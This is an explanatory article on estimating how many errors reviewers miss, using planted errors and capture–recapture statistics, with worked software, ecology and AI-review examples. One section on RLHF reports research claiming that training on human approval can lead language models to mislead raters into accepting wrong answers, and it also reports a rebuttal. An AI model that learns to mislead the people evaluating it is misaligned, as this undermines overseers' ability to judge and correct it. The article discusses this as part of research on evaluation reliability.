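# Planted errors and capture–recapture: estimating how many flaws reviewers miss

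## What is being estimated, and why it cannot be counted

Planted errors and capture–recapture are two methods for estimating how many flaws reviewers have missed in a document, program or other material. In the first method, an organizer adds known errors to the material before the review and counts how many the reviewer reports. Capture–recapture estimates the size of a population from the overlap between two or more samples. In a review, the samples are the lists of errors that different reviewers compile independently. The arithmetic comes from ecology, where researchers use it to count fish and hares. Software engineers borrowed it to evaluate inspections of specifications and code, and researchers now use planted errors to test AI systems that review scientific papers.

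A reviewer checks a document and hands in a list of 30 errors. The list looks the same whether the document contained 32 errors, in which case the review went very well, or 60, in which case half of them are still there.

The *catch rate* is the share of the errors present that a reviewer reports. A reviewer who reports 30 errors has a catch rate of 94% if 32 were present and 50% if 60 were. The *miss rate* is one minus the catch rate, so 6% or 50%. Calculating either rate requires the total number of errors present, which nobody knows.

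A *false alarm* is a report of an error where there is none. If the document's author shows that four of the 30 flagged passages were correct, the reviewer has caught 26 errors and raised four false alarms. A catch rate means little without the number of false alarms, since a reviewer who flagged every sentence would catch every error. *Prevalence* is the share of reviewed items that contain an error. Suppose the document has 200 paragraphs, with at most one error in each. Prevalence is then 16% if there were 32 errors and 30% if there were 60. It also depends on whether an item is a paragraph, a page or a whole paper.

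*EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, reports values for some of these. Experts checked the system's ratings, some of which were planted errors. They clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, so the miss rate was 56% and the false-alarm rate was 10%. The catch rate rose with the size of the error, from 29% for ratings two points off to 55% for ratings four points off. The 44% is therefore an average over a particular mix of errors, and a study with a larger share of four-point errors would probably have reported a higher catch rate.

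### Planted errors, natural errors and what remains

A *planted error* is one that somebody put into the material on purpose and recorded, in order to check whether reviewers detect it. Other names for it are seeded, inserted or injected error. A *natural error* arose in the ordinary making of the material. Four letters stand for the counts:

| Symbol | Meaning | Known after the review? |
|---|---|---|
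| N | natural errors in the material | no |
| n | natural errors the reviewer found | yes, after someone has removed the false alarms |
| S | planted errors in the material | yes |
| s | planted errors the reviewer found | yes |

Suppose the organizer planted 20 errors in the example document, and the reviewer found 15 of them on top of the 30 natural ones. The observed miss rate on planted errors is 1 − s/S, or 25%. The miss rate on natural errors is 1 − n/N, which nobody can calculate without knowing N. The number of natural errors left in the document, N − n, depends on both the miss rate and how many there were to begin with. A 25% miss rate leaves 1 error in a document that had 4, and 100 in a document that had 400.

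Estimating how many natural errors remain from the catch rate for planted ones requires an assumption about the *detectability ratio*, the catch rate for natural errors divided by the catch rate for planted ones. Consider a reviewer who catches 15 of 20 planted errors and finds 30 natural ones. If the document held 40 natural errors, the reviewer caught 75% of both kinds, so the ratio is 1, the planted errors are fair stand-ins, and 10 natural errors remain. If it held 32, the natural errors were easier to catch, the ratio is 1.25, and two remain. If it held 60, the ratio is 0.67 and 30 remain. Only evidence about the ratio can narrow this range.

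In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 of them and the worst caught 30. The best system therefore missed 29% of the planted errors, but it could miss a higher or lower share of the mistakes psychologists make on their own. Litvak states that it is unknown how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. The test also did not measure false alarms.

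Reading the document again more carefully raises n, but it does not show how many flaws remain, so it cannot give N. An answer key would give N, as in a multiple-choice test, but material with an answer key seldom needs a reviewer. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) says that nobody can know the total for software before the system has been in operation.

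Omissions are harder still. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which deals with AI-drafted legal documents, points out that a misquoted source is on the page for someone to check, whereas nothing on the page points to a precedent that the draft should have cited. The only way to find the gap is to redo the work. The paper also argues that statistical methods do not apply to such a document, because it is a single piece of writing, not a closed set of items with a known denominator. That is a fair objection to any confident figure for N, since lawyers may disagree about how many things a brief should have mentioned. It has less force against S, because whoever deletes a passage on purpose knows that it is missing. Litvak deleted passages, and all seven errors that no system caught were deletions.

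### Who needs the number

Software teams need to know N − n, the number of defects an inspection missed, to decide whether to inspect a document again. Briand and colleagues describe two ways of deciding without estimating it, and both can go wrong. A team can compare the number of defects found with its historical average, but a low count may come from a good document or a poor inspection. It can also set upper and lower limits on the defects found per page, but this may tempt inspectors to find just enough to pass. An estimate of N − n addresses the decision directly. Journal editors face a similar difficulty with referees, because a report that lists two small problems may reflect a sound paper or a hurried reading.

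Developers of language models also need the number because of how they train the models. A language model first learns to continue text. Developers then commonly apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes. People compare pairs of the model's outputs and say which they prefer. A separate program, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. The developers then adjust the language model so that its outputs score well with the reward model.

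RLHF rewards answers that raters approve of, whether or not they are correct. If raters overlook a certain kind of error, the reward model learns to score answers containing it highly, and training can make the error more common. RLHF thus assumes that raters recognize good performance, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes, and developers rarely show that they do. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites a review in which most of the major RLHF papers gave no figures for rater agreement in their methods sections. Even high agreement would not show that raters recognize good performance, because raters also agree when they overlook the same flaw.

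Researchers dispute how much harm this does in practice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long story. RLHF raised the share of wrong answers people accepted from 41% to 65% in one version of the experiment and from 47% to 70% in another. They call this share a false positive rate, but in the terms used here it is a miss rate. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found from the code that the training program had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer, and that the reward model was never given the story. When they corrected these faults in one version and switched to a newer model, training raised the share of correct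 answers from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the sign of a problem. They did not repeat the tests with people, and they accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

The reported *increase* in the miss rate therefore looks unreliable as evidence about ordinary RLHF. The starting rate depends much less on the disputed training, and it is already high, with 41% to 47% of wrong answers accepted. Errors also get into real training data. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used AI models to look for mistakes in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless. They found hundreds, which gives a value for n but not for N.

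### Marked fish

Ecologists faced the same problem much earlier. They cannot count every fish in a lake, so they mark some and see how many they catch again. Krebs (2021), in *Estimating Abundance in Animal and Plant Populations*, traces the principle to John Graunt, who used it in 1662 to estimate the population of London, and its first use in ecology to the Danish fisheries biologist C.G.J. Petersen in 1896.

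The software-testing textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) explains planted errors through an imaginary lake that holds chub and trout. The wildlife service nets 1,000 chub, tags them and puts them back. Anglers then catch 50 tagged chub and 300 untagged ones. They have caught one in 20 of the tagged chub, so the 300 should also be about one in 20 of the untagged chub, which puts the untagged population at roughly 6,000. The same ratio can be used to estimate the number of trout from the anglers' catch only if trout are as easy to catch as chub.

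Planted errors correspond to the chub and natural errors to the trout. The organizer plants S errors and measures the share the reviewer catches, and the seeding formula simply applies that share to the natural errors. This assumes that *planted and natural errors are equally catchable*. The wildlife service could avoid this assumption by tagging some trout, but a tester can't tag a natural error without first finding it, and as noted in the chapter, nobody can then erase the knowledge that it is there.

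Fisheries science has a close counterpart to planted errors, and there the assumption that planted items are found as often as real ones failed measurably. Scientists who tag wild tuna in the Pacific need to know how often crews and canneries report the tags on caught fish. To find out, observers on fishing vessels slip tagged fish into the catch and see how many are reported. Peatman, Gislard and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Tag Seeding Data for the 2026 Bigeye and Yellowfin Assessments*, analyzed 10,539 such fish, of which finders reported 6,258, or 59%. About a fifth of the planted fish carried two tags, while more than 99.7% of the wild fish in the tagging program carried one. Finders reported the double-tagged fish more often, perhaps because two tags are easier to see or because a fish seldom loses both. Adjusting for this difference was the main reason the new estimates of the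 reporting rate were 10–24% lower than those of 2023.

Secrecy also mattered. In 2024 crews reported 52% of the fish that observers had tagged in plain sight, but 24% of those tagged in secret. A review could have a similar problem, because a reviewer who knows that somebody has planted errors may look harder than usual.

The bias can run in either direction. Briand and colleagues cite an objection by Musa and colleagues that planted software defects are much easier to find than natural ones. McAleese and colleagues report that people found the bugs paid programmers put into ChatGPT's code harder to catch than the natural bugs in a comparison set. But those programmers were told to make their bugs subtle, and the comparison set contained only natural bugs that a human rater had already caught. Any set of known natural errors is skewed toward easier ones to some degree, because the hardest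 errors to find are the least likely to be included.

Capture–recapture uses two samples of the natural population instead of planted errors. Krebs gives the example of a snowshoe hare survey in Minnesota in the winter of 1932–33. Trappers tagged and released 948 hares and later caught 421, of which 167 had tags. Since 40% of the second catch had tags, the 948 were presumably about 40% of all the hares, which gives a population of nearly 2,400. Briand and colleagues apply this to inspections by treating each inspector as a round of trapping. An error that one inspector finds and another finds again counts as recaptured. A large overlap suggests that few errors remain, and the overlap formula estimates how many.

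This method uses only natural errors, so it doesn't depend on planted errors resembling them, but it does assume that the samples are independent and that all errors are equally catchable. If the second reviewer has seen the first one's list, the overlap grows even though the number of remaining errors hasn't changed, and the estimate comes out too low. Differences in how likely reviewers are to catch each error, known as *heterogeneity*, have the same effect even when the reviewers never speak to each other. They will both notice a misspelled heading and may both pass over a faulty step in an argument, so their lists agree well and the document seems nearly clean. Krebs notes that such estimates only ever refer to the "catchable population", so errors that the reviewers cannot catch stay out of the estimate however many times they check the document.

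## Calculating what remains from the planted errors that were caught

In 1972 Harlan Mills, in a technical report for IBM's Federal Systems Division, proposed planting errors in a program to estimate how many natural ones it contained. Gerald Weinberg had suggested planting errors two years earlier, but as a way to train and motivate programmers. Mills's estimator uses the same proportion as the tagged fish. If both kinds of error are equally easy to catch, then

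n/N ≈ s/S, and therefore N ≈ nS/s

In an example from Pfleeger's *Software Quality* (1998), testers find 70 of 100 planted faults, which suggests that about 30% of the natural faults are still in the program. In the example document, reviewers caught 15 of 20 planted errors and found 30 natural ones, so the estimate of N is 30 × 20/15 = 40, which leaves an estimated 10 natural errors.

Some versions of the formula use all the errors found, planted and natural together, and so estimate N + S. It is then easy to forget to subtract the planted errors. The blog post *Estimating the Number of Defects in Source Code* imagines a system with 15 planted defects, in which testers find 35 defects, six of them planted. The post estimates a total of 88, subtracts the 35 found, and concludes that about 53 remain. But nine of those 53 are planted defects that the testers missed, which whoever planted them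 can delete, so about 44 natural defects remain.

The same arithmetic works for people. Laska and Meisner (1993), in *A plant-capture method for estimating the size of a population*, present it as a way to estimate a population's size from a single sample. The US Census Bureau used the approach in five cities in 1990 to estimate how many homeless people lived on the streets. The planted people have to be otherwise indistinguishable from everyone else.

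### The most likely value of N

The proportion doesn't account for luck. A reviewer who catches three in four errors on average will sometimes catch 13 of 20 and sometimes 17. *Maximum likelihood* is a general method for estimating an unknown number from a result that depends partly on luck. It picks the value of N that would make the observed result most probable.

*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force's Rome Air Development Center, explains the calculation with an urn. The planted errors are red balls and the natural errors are white ones. A blindfolded person draws n + s balls without putting any back. The *hypergeometric distribution* gives the probability that exactly s of them are red:

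P = C(S, s) × C(N, n) / C(N + S, n + s)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The numerator counts the draws that contain s red and n white balls, and the denominator counts all draws of that size. The formula doesn't include the reviewer's catch rate. If all errors are equally easy to catch, that rate affects how many balls the reviewer draws, but every set of 45 balls is equally likely.

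To find the best N, compare the probability at N with the probability at N − 1. Nearly everything cancels, which leaves

P(N) / P(N − 1) = N(N + S − n − s) / [(N − n)(N + S)]

This ratio is greater than 1 when N is below nS/s and less than 1 when N is above it, so the probability rises until N reaches nS/s and then falls. Maximum likelihood therefore gives Mills's formula, rounded down to a whole number. If nS/s is a whole number, it ties with the number below it, as 40 does with 39 in the example. *Maximum Likelihood Estimates for the Hypergeometric Software Reliability Model* (Padberg, 2002) uses the same ratio to find, without calculus, the most likely number of defects after a long series of tests.

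The formula has a small upward bias because s is in the denominator. The 1977 report gives an example with 80 natural errors and 20 planted ones, in which the tester finds 25 errors in total. On average, five of those will be planted, which gives the correct estimate of 80. If four are planted, the estimate is 105, and if six are planted, it is 63. Catching one planted error too few therefore throws the estimate off by more than catching one too many. With 25 errors found, the estimate also can't fall between 80 and 105.

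The report recommends a modified estimate when planted and natural errors together exceed about 50. In the notation used here it simplifies to n(S + 1)/(s + 1), which gives 39.4 in the worked example. The report compares the two estimates for a program with 270 errors, 60 of them planted, whose tester finds 60. On average, Mills's formula puts the total at 284 and the modified one puts it at 270. But removing the bias reduces the typical error of a single estimate only from 68 to 60.

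### How many planted errors a useful interval needs

An estimate of 10 remaining errors needs a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value in, say, 95% of repeated reviews. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) shows how to obtain correct confidence limits for Mills's method, both when the sample size is fixed and when testing is sequential.

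In the fixed case, the tester might decide in advance to collect 45 errors, leaving the number of planted ones to chance. In the sequential case, the tester might stop at the fifteenth planted error, so chance determines how many natural errors have been found by then. Both procedures can end with 15 planted and 30 natural errors. The two probabilities of that result differ only by the factor s/(n + s), which does not involve N, so the most likely N is the same. The confidence limits can differ because they depend on which other results the procedure could have produced, so a study should state its stopping rule.

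In the worked example, the reviewer caught 15 of the 20 planted errors, so the exact 95% interval for the catch rate is about 51% to 91%. A reviewer with a true rate of 51% would catch 15 or more only 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 91% would catch 15 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Dividing the 30 natural errors caught by these two rates gives an N of about 59 or 33. Uncertainty about the catch rate alone therefore puts the number of errors remaining between about 3 and 29.

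Even that range is too narrow, because luck affects the natural errors as well. A reviewer who catches 75% of errors on average will not always catch exactly 30 out of 40. The hypergeometric distribution accounts for both sources of luck and gives an interval of 1 to 33. The table shows how the interval changes with more planted errors, if the reviewer always catches 75% of them and finds 30 natural ones.

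| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate | Natural errors remaining, from the catch rate alone | Natural errors remaining, with both kinds of luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 51–91% | 3–29 | 1–33 |
| 40 | 30 | 59–87% | 4–21 | 2–26 |
| 100 | 75 | 65–83% | 6–16 | 3–21 |
| 200 | 150 | 68–81% | 7–14 | 3–20 |
| no limit | 75% | exactly 75% | 10 | 4–18 |

Increasing the number of planted errors from 20 to 100 lowers the upper end of the range from 33 to 21, and adding another 100 lowers it only to 20. Even knowing the catch rate exactly would narrow the range only to 4 to 18, because the document has only a few dozen natural errors.

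A rough formula is useful for planning. The standard error, which is the typical size of an error due to luck, is about this fraction of N:

√[(1 − catch rate) × (1/s + 1/n)]

In the example this is √[0.25 × (1/15 + 1/30)], or 16%, which is about six errors. The smaller of s and n contributes most to the sum, so once the planted catches outnumber the natural ones, planting more errors adds little precision. A document with 100 planted errors and 40 of its own would also be strange to review.

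Pooling several documents makes the estimate more precise. Suppose a reviewer reads ten documents, catches 150 of 200 planted errors and finds 300 natural ones. About 100 natural errors remain in the batch, with a 95% interval of roughly 60 to 140, which is far narrower relative to the estimate than the interval of 1 to 33. However, the estimate does not show which documents contain the remaining errors. The interval will also be too narrow if the reviewer was alert on some days and tired on others, since the calculation treats every catch as independent.

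*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* describes a similar planning procedure. The tester roughly guesses the total number of errors, decides how large a standard error is tolerable, and uses a curve to determine how many errors to plant and how many to find. With a guess of 150 and a tolerable standard error of 30, the tester might plant 50 errors and continue until 40 have been found, about 13 of them planted. That would leave about 73 natural errors, give or take 30. This estimate may be precise enough to decide whether a program needs more testing, but not to certify that it is nearly free of errors.

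### When the reviewer catches all of them, or none

If the reviewer catches all 20 planted errors, Mills's formula gives N = n, an estimate that no natural errors remain. It would give the same estimate if the reviewer had caught the only error planted. The interval is more informative. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 86% catches all 20 about one time in 20. At that rate, if the reviewer found 30 natural errors, as many as five could remain. If the reviewer had caught ten out of ten, the corresponding rate would be 74%, and about ten could remain.

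Mills had a separate rule for testing a claim that a program has at most k natural errors. Testers continue until they have found all S planted errors. If they have found more than k natural errors by then, the claim is false. Otherwise, the rule assigns the claim a confidence of S/(S + k + 1).

To derive this formula, suppose that the claim is false and the program has k + 1 natural errors. Consider the order in which the testers would find all S + k + 1 errors. They will fail to expose the claim only if the last error in that order is natural, because they will then find the last planted error before the last natural one. If all errors are equally easy to find, the probability of this is (k + 1)/(S + k + 1), so the probability of exposing the claim is S/(S + k + 1).

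Ten planted errors give 91% confidence in the claim that a program has no natural errors, and 49 give 98%. Pfleeger reports these figures too, but with a formula that has S − k + 1 in the denominator. The minus sign must be a mistake, because it would give 150% confidence for six planted errors and a claim of at most three natural ones. The testing company QATestLab's *Estimation of Number of Errors. Mills Model. Part II* has the plus sign, which gives 60%.

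Pfleeger also interprets a confidence of 95% as a 0.95 probability that the software has no faults, but the derivation gives only the chance that the testers would have found a natural error if there had been one. The probability that the software has no faults also depends on how likely that was before testing, and for a large new program that likelihood is close to zero.

Finding the last planted error can take a very long time. Pfleeger describes a 1974 modification by F.R. Richards that uses the number found so far. For a claim that there are no natural errors, the same reasoning gives a confidence of s/(S + 1), so a tester who has found 15 of 20 planted errors and no natural ones can have 71% confidence in that claim. Mills's estimator doesn't help here because when n = 0 it gives N = 0 whatever the catch rate, although the number of errors a reviewer could plausibly have missed depends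 on that rate. A reviewer with a 75% catch rate would miss both of two natural errors about 6% of the time, and one with a 20% catch rate would miss all of 13 about as often.

If the reviewer catches none of the planted errors, the formula divides by zero. The likelihood keeps rising as N grows, so no maximum-likelihood estimate exists, as Padberg proves for the general model. The 1977 report avoids this by counting half a catch. With 20 planted errors and 30 natural ones found, that gives an N of 1,180, whereas the report's modified formula gives 630. Neither figure deserves much trust, but the data do support a lower limit. If the true catch rate were above 14%, the reviewer would have had a better than 95% chance of catching at least one planted error. A rate of 14% or less means that the document had at least about 215 natural errors.

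That limit still assumes that both kinds of error are equally easy to catch. If a reviewer finds 30 natural errors and none of the 20 planted ones, that is fairly good evidence that the planted ones are harder to catch. It makes more sense to examine the planted errors next than to report that hundreds of natural ones remain.

### When one kind of error is easier to catch

Let the catch rate be p for planted errors and q for natural ones. With large numbers, s/S settles near p and n settles near qN. Mills's estimate therefore tends to

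nS/s → qN/p = N × (q/p)

The fraction q/p is the detectability ratio. A ratio of 1.2 makes the estimate 20% too high, and a ratio of 0.8 makes it 20% too low. In an abstract on software faults, Andrews (2005) reports that faults planted by hand seem harder to detect than real ones, which would make the ratio greater than 1.

The error in the number *remaining* is larger. In the example, the formula gives 10, but three remain if the reviewer catches 90% of natural errors, and 30 remain if the reviewer catches 50%. The estimate is wrong by a factor of three in both cases, although the detectability ratio is only 1.2 at 90% and 0.67 at 50%.

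There is a general rule behind this. The estimated remainder divided by the true remainder tends to

[q/(1 − q)] / [p/(1 − p)]

which is the odds of catching a natural error divided by the odds of catching a planted one. A catch rate of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, 90% means 9 to 1, and 50% means 1 to 1. Near the top of the scale, small differences in the catch rate are large differences in the odds. If reviewers catch 98% of planted errors and 95% of natural ones, the detectability ratio is 0.97, which looks harmless. The odds are 49 to 1 and 19 to 1, so the formula finds fewer than half of the natural errors that remain.

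Planting more errors makes this worse in one respect. The confidence limits account only for chance, so the interval narrows around the wrong number. Suppose again that 30 natural errors remain because the reviewer catches only half of them. With 20 planted errors, the interval of 1 to 33 includes the true number, but with 200 the interval is 3 to 20 and the true number is well above it.

The estimate goes wrong when the planted errors differ from the original ones in how hard they are to find. Errors within each group can vary in difficulty without affecting the estimate, as long as the mix is the same in both. The 1977 report gives the example of a program with 2,000 errors, 100 of them planted. In both groups, 60% of the errors are easy, 30% medium and 10% hard. The tester finds 40% of the easy errors, a sixth of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, for a total of 580, of which 29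 are planted. The estimated total is 580 × 100/29 = 2,000, which is exactly right even though the tester found no hard errors. Without planted errors that were just as hard, the tester would have had no sign that the hard ones existed.

Planting errors in the right proportions requires knowing the proportions among the natural errors, which nobody knows before the review. The report instead proposes a separate estimate for each level of difficulty, but this gives no usable figure for a level at which the tester has found nothing. A related correction is to make a separate estimate for each type of error. The report tests none of this on real programs, leaving the experiment to a later report, and starts from the "rash assumption that basically the process works".

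The ratio also depends on how long the review lasts. Suppose a reviewer notices natural errors at half the hourly rate of planted ones, and both rates stay constant. By the time the reviewer has caught 75% of the planted errors, they have caught 50% of the natural ones, and the ratio is 0.67. After twice as long, they have caught 94% and 75%, and the ratio is 0.8. A detectability ratio from a leisurely study may therefore not apply to a hurried review, even with the same errors and the same reviewer. Although the ratio rises with time, the estimate of how many errors remain falls from a third of the true number to a fifth.

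### Whether planting is worth the effort

A team that records when it finds each fault can estimate the total without planting any. As the team removes faults, it finds new ones less often, and the rate of decline shows how many are left. Lloyd, Yip and Chan (1999), in *Estimating the Number of Faults*, compared this *removal* design with a *recapture* design, in which the team marks each fault and counts how often it turns up again. They then added planted faults to both designs. They assumed that all faults, planted or real, are equally easy to detect.

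Planted faults greatly improve the estimate early in testing. For a program with 400 real faults, after enough testing to find about 18% of them, the removal design has a standard error of 737, so the estimate is useless. Adding 40 planted faults reduces the standard error to 139. With so little testing, the discovery rate has barely begun to decline, and many faults that are hard to find produce much the same record as fewer faults that are easy to find. Planted faults help distinguish these cases because the team knows how many there are and can see how quickly they are found.

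Lloyd and colleagues found that, by one measure, planting no longer helps in the removal design once the team has detected roughly two thirds of the faults. By then new discoveries have clearly declined, and that decline gives much the same information as the planted faults would. In the recapture design, repeat sightings already show how easy faults are to find, so planting helps less from the start and makes little difference once about 60% of faults have been detected.

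This conclusion assumes that every detection takes the same effort, whether the fault is real or planted, new or already known. Suppose the team has time for 280 detections. Without planting, all 280 are of real faults and the standard error is 39. With 200 planted faults, about 93 of the detections are of planted ones, and the paper's formula gives a standard error of 36. The extra precision is barely worth having, and the team finds about 93 fewer real faults.

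If detecting planted faults takes no extra effort, the team can test for as long as before, find the same 280 real faults, and also detect about 140 planted ones. The standard error then falls from 39 to about 21. Lloyd and colleagues acknowledge that it might not always be reasonable to assume that planted and real faults take equal effort. In a document review, that assumption seems to overstate the effort for planted errors, because checking a report against a list of known errors takes seconds, while confirming a natural error can take an expert an hour. But these figures leave out the effort of making the planted errors.

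The two-thirds threshold is also of little use for a single reviewer's list of errors. The removal design needs the time each fault was found, and the recapture design needs repeat detections of the same fault. An ordinary review report has neither, so N cannot be estimated without planted errors or a second reviewer's list.

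## Calculating what remains from the overlap between reviewers

Suppose two reviewers read the same document separately. The first finds 24 errors and the second finds 20, and 12 errors are on both lists. Together they have found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 different errors, all of them natural.

The first reviewer's 24 errors can now serve as the planted errors. The second reviewer caught 12 of them, a catch rate of 50%. If the second reviewer's 20 errors are likewise half of all the errors in the document, the total is 40. The calculation also works the other way round, since the first reviewer caught 12 of the second one's 20, or 60%, and 24 is 60% of 40. Together the reviewers have found 32 different errors, so an estimated eight remain.

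If n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of errors on both, the estimate is

N ≈ n₁n₂/m

Ecologists call this the *Lincoln–Petersen estimator*. According to Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example*, Chandra Sekar and Edward Deming published it for demographers in 1949, and the mathematician George Pólya applied it to proofreaders in 1976. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) reports that in 1973 S.L. Basin proposed using a second software tester instead of Mills's planted errors.

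### The errors on neither list

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive the same estimate from a table with one unknown cell:

| | Second reviewer found it | Second reviewer missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer found it** | 12 | 12 |
| **First reviewer missed it** | 8 | ? |

The reviewers are independent if the second is equally likely to find an error whether or not the first found it. The second reviewer's catches and misses should then be in the same proportion in both rows. They are equal in the top row, so they should also be equal in the bottom row, which makes the unknown cell 8. In general, the estimated number of missed errors is (n₁ − m)(n₂ − m)/m.

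Like Mills's formula, this one tends to run high in small samples, and it has no value when the overlap is zero. Chapman's correction for small samples is

N ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

which gives 25 × 21/13 − 1 = 39.4 in the example. It is the same as dividing by m + 1 instead of m when estimating the missed errors, so that 12 × 8/13 = 7.4 remain. A reader named Ralph Winter suggested that version after Pólya's article appeared. El-Emam and Laitenberger recommend Chapman's estimator for two reviewers on the basis of their simulations.

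The hypergeometric calculation for planted errors also works here, with the first reviewer's list as the tagged population. It gives a 95% interval of 1 to 28 missed errors, about as wide as the interval from 20 planted errors. For planning, a rough standard error is √[N(1 − p)(1 − q)/(pq)], where p and q are the two catch rates. In the example, it is about five errors.

Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, proves an upper bound on how often the estimate can be far off. The bound is very cautious. If each reviewer catches half of the errors, it guarantees an estimate within 20% of the truth 95% of the time only for documents with more than about 34,000 errors, whereas the rough standard error suggests that about 100 are enough. More importantly, the theorem assumes that the reviewers are independent and that each is as likely to catch one error as another.

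### Easy errors, hard errors and specialists

Suppose a document has 100 errors. Fifty are easy, and each reviewer catches 90% of them. The other 50 are hard, and each reviewer catches 10% of them. Each reviewer can expect to find 45 easy errors and 5 hard ones, or 50 in total. Both will find 81% of the easy errors and 1% of the hard ones, which is 40.5 + 0.5 = 41 shared errors. The estimate is 50 × 50/41 ≈ 61.

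The two reviewers have found 59 different errors between them, so the formula estimates that about two remain. In fact 41 remain, nearly all of them hard to find. The reviewers did not confer, but the errors the first reviewer found are probably easy ones, so the second reviewer catches 82% of them. The formula uses that 82% as the second reviewer's catch rate for all errors, when each reviewer's actual rate is 50%.

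The more the errors vary in how easy they are to catch, the further the estimate falls below the true number of errors, N. When both reviewers have the same chance of catching any given error, the estimate tends to N/(1 + CV²), where CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of those chances across errors divided by their mean. Here CV is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so the estimate tends to 100/1.64, or about 61.

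Estimates of a penned animal population show the same bias. Chao (1987), in *Estimating the Population Size for Capture—Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability*, describes a study in which Edwards and Eberhardt put 135 wild cottontail rabbits in a four-acre enclosure and trapped them for 18 nights. Two estimators that assume equal catchability gave 96 and 97. The bias remained after 18 nights because some rabbits were hard to trap throughout. Tierney (1983), in *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, warned that a model with one fixed detection probability can be extremely misleading when some misprints are easier to detect than others.

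When reviewers look for different things, the estimate comes out too high. Suppose the 100 errors are 50 mistakes in arithmetic and 50 in wording. One reviewer catches 90% of the arithmetic mistakes and 10% of the wording mistakes, and the other does the reverse. Each still finds 50, but they have only nine in common, so the estimate is 2,500/9 = 278. Together they have found 91 different errors, so the formula implies that 187 remain, when only nine do. Dividing the work this way finds many more errors than having both reviewers look for the same kind, but it makes the overlap estimate unreliable.

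The *odds ratio* describes both cases. It is the number of errors that both reviewers found times the number that neither found, divided by the product of the two numbers that only one of them found. It is 1 if the reviewers find errors independently, about 21 in the example with easy and hard errors, and about 1/21 in the example with specialists. If we knew the odds ratio, we could correct the estimated number of missed errors by multiplying it by that ratio. In the example with lists of 24 and 20, an odds ratio of 2 would mean that 16 errors remain, and an odds ratio of 0.5 would mean that four remain.

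We can't calculate the odds ratio from two lists alone, because that requires the unknown cell. In *Sensitivity and Uncertainty Analysis for Two-Stream Capture-Recapture in Epidemiological Surveillance*, Chen therefore tries a range of values for the unknown quantity and recalculates N for each. With only two reviewers, reporting such a range is more honest than reporting a single figure.

### Four models for several reviewers

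With more reviewers, the data are a table with a row for each error and a column for each reviewer. In this made-up example, four reviewers find 12 different errors, and a 1 means the reviewer found that error.

| Error | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Reviewer 4 | Times found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
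| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **8** | **6** | **5** | **3** | **22** |

Errors that nobody found would be rows of zeros, and the task is to estimate how many such rows are missing from the table. Any two columns give a Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total number of errors, N, but the estimate is poor with so few errors. Reviewers 2 and 3 found six and five errors, with three in common, which gives N = 6 × 5 / 3 = 10, fewer than the 12 already in the table.

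In *Statistical Inference from Capture Data on Closed Animal Populations*, Otis, Burnham and colleagues (1978) set out a family of models for tables like this. Briand and colleagues use four of them for inspections. The models differ in their assumptions about how likely a given reviewer is to catch a given error.

| Model | Do reviewers differ? | Do errors differ? | Chance of a catch |
|---|---|---|---|
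| M₀ | no | no | the same everywhere |
| Mₜ | yes | no | depends on the reviewer |
| Mₕ | no | yes | depends on the error |
| Mₜₕ | yes | yes | a factor for the reviewer times a factor for the error |

The t stands for time, because ecologists trap on different days and animals stay in their homes when it rains. The h stands for heterogeneity. Otis and colleagues also model animals that seek out or avoid traps after their first capture. Briand and colleagues leave this model out because its estimators depend on the order of the trapping days, and reviewers who work in parallel have no natural order.

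The Lincoln–Petersen estimator belongs to Mₜ, so a strong reviewer and a weak one do not bias it. Its extension to four reviewers uses the fact that, if all errors are equally easy to catch, the share that everyone misses is the product of the four miss rates. With D for the number of different errors found, this means

1 − D/N = (1 − n₁/N)(1 − n₂/N)(1 − n₃/N)(1 − n₄/N)

Trying different values of N shows that the two sides are equal at about 13.5, so only one or two errors remain. M₀ replaces the four totals with their average, 5.5, and gives 13.8.

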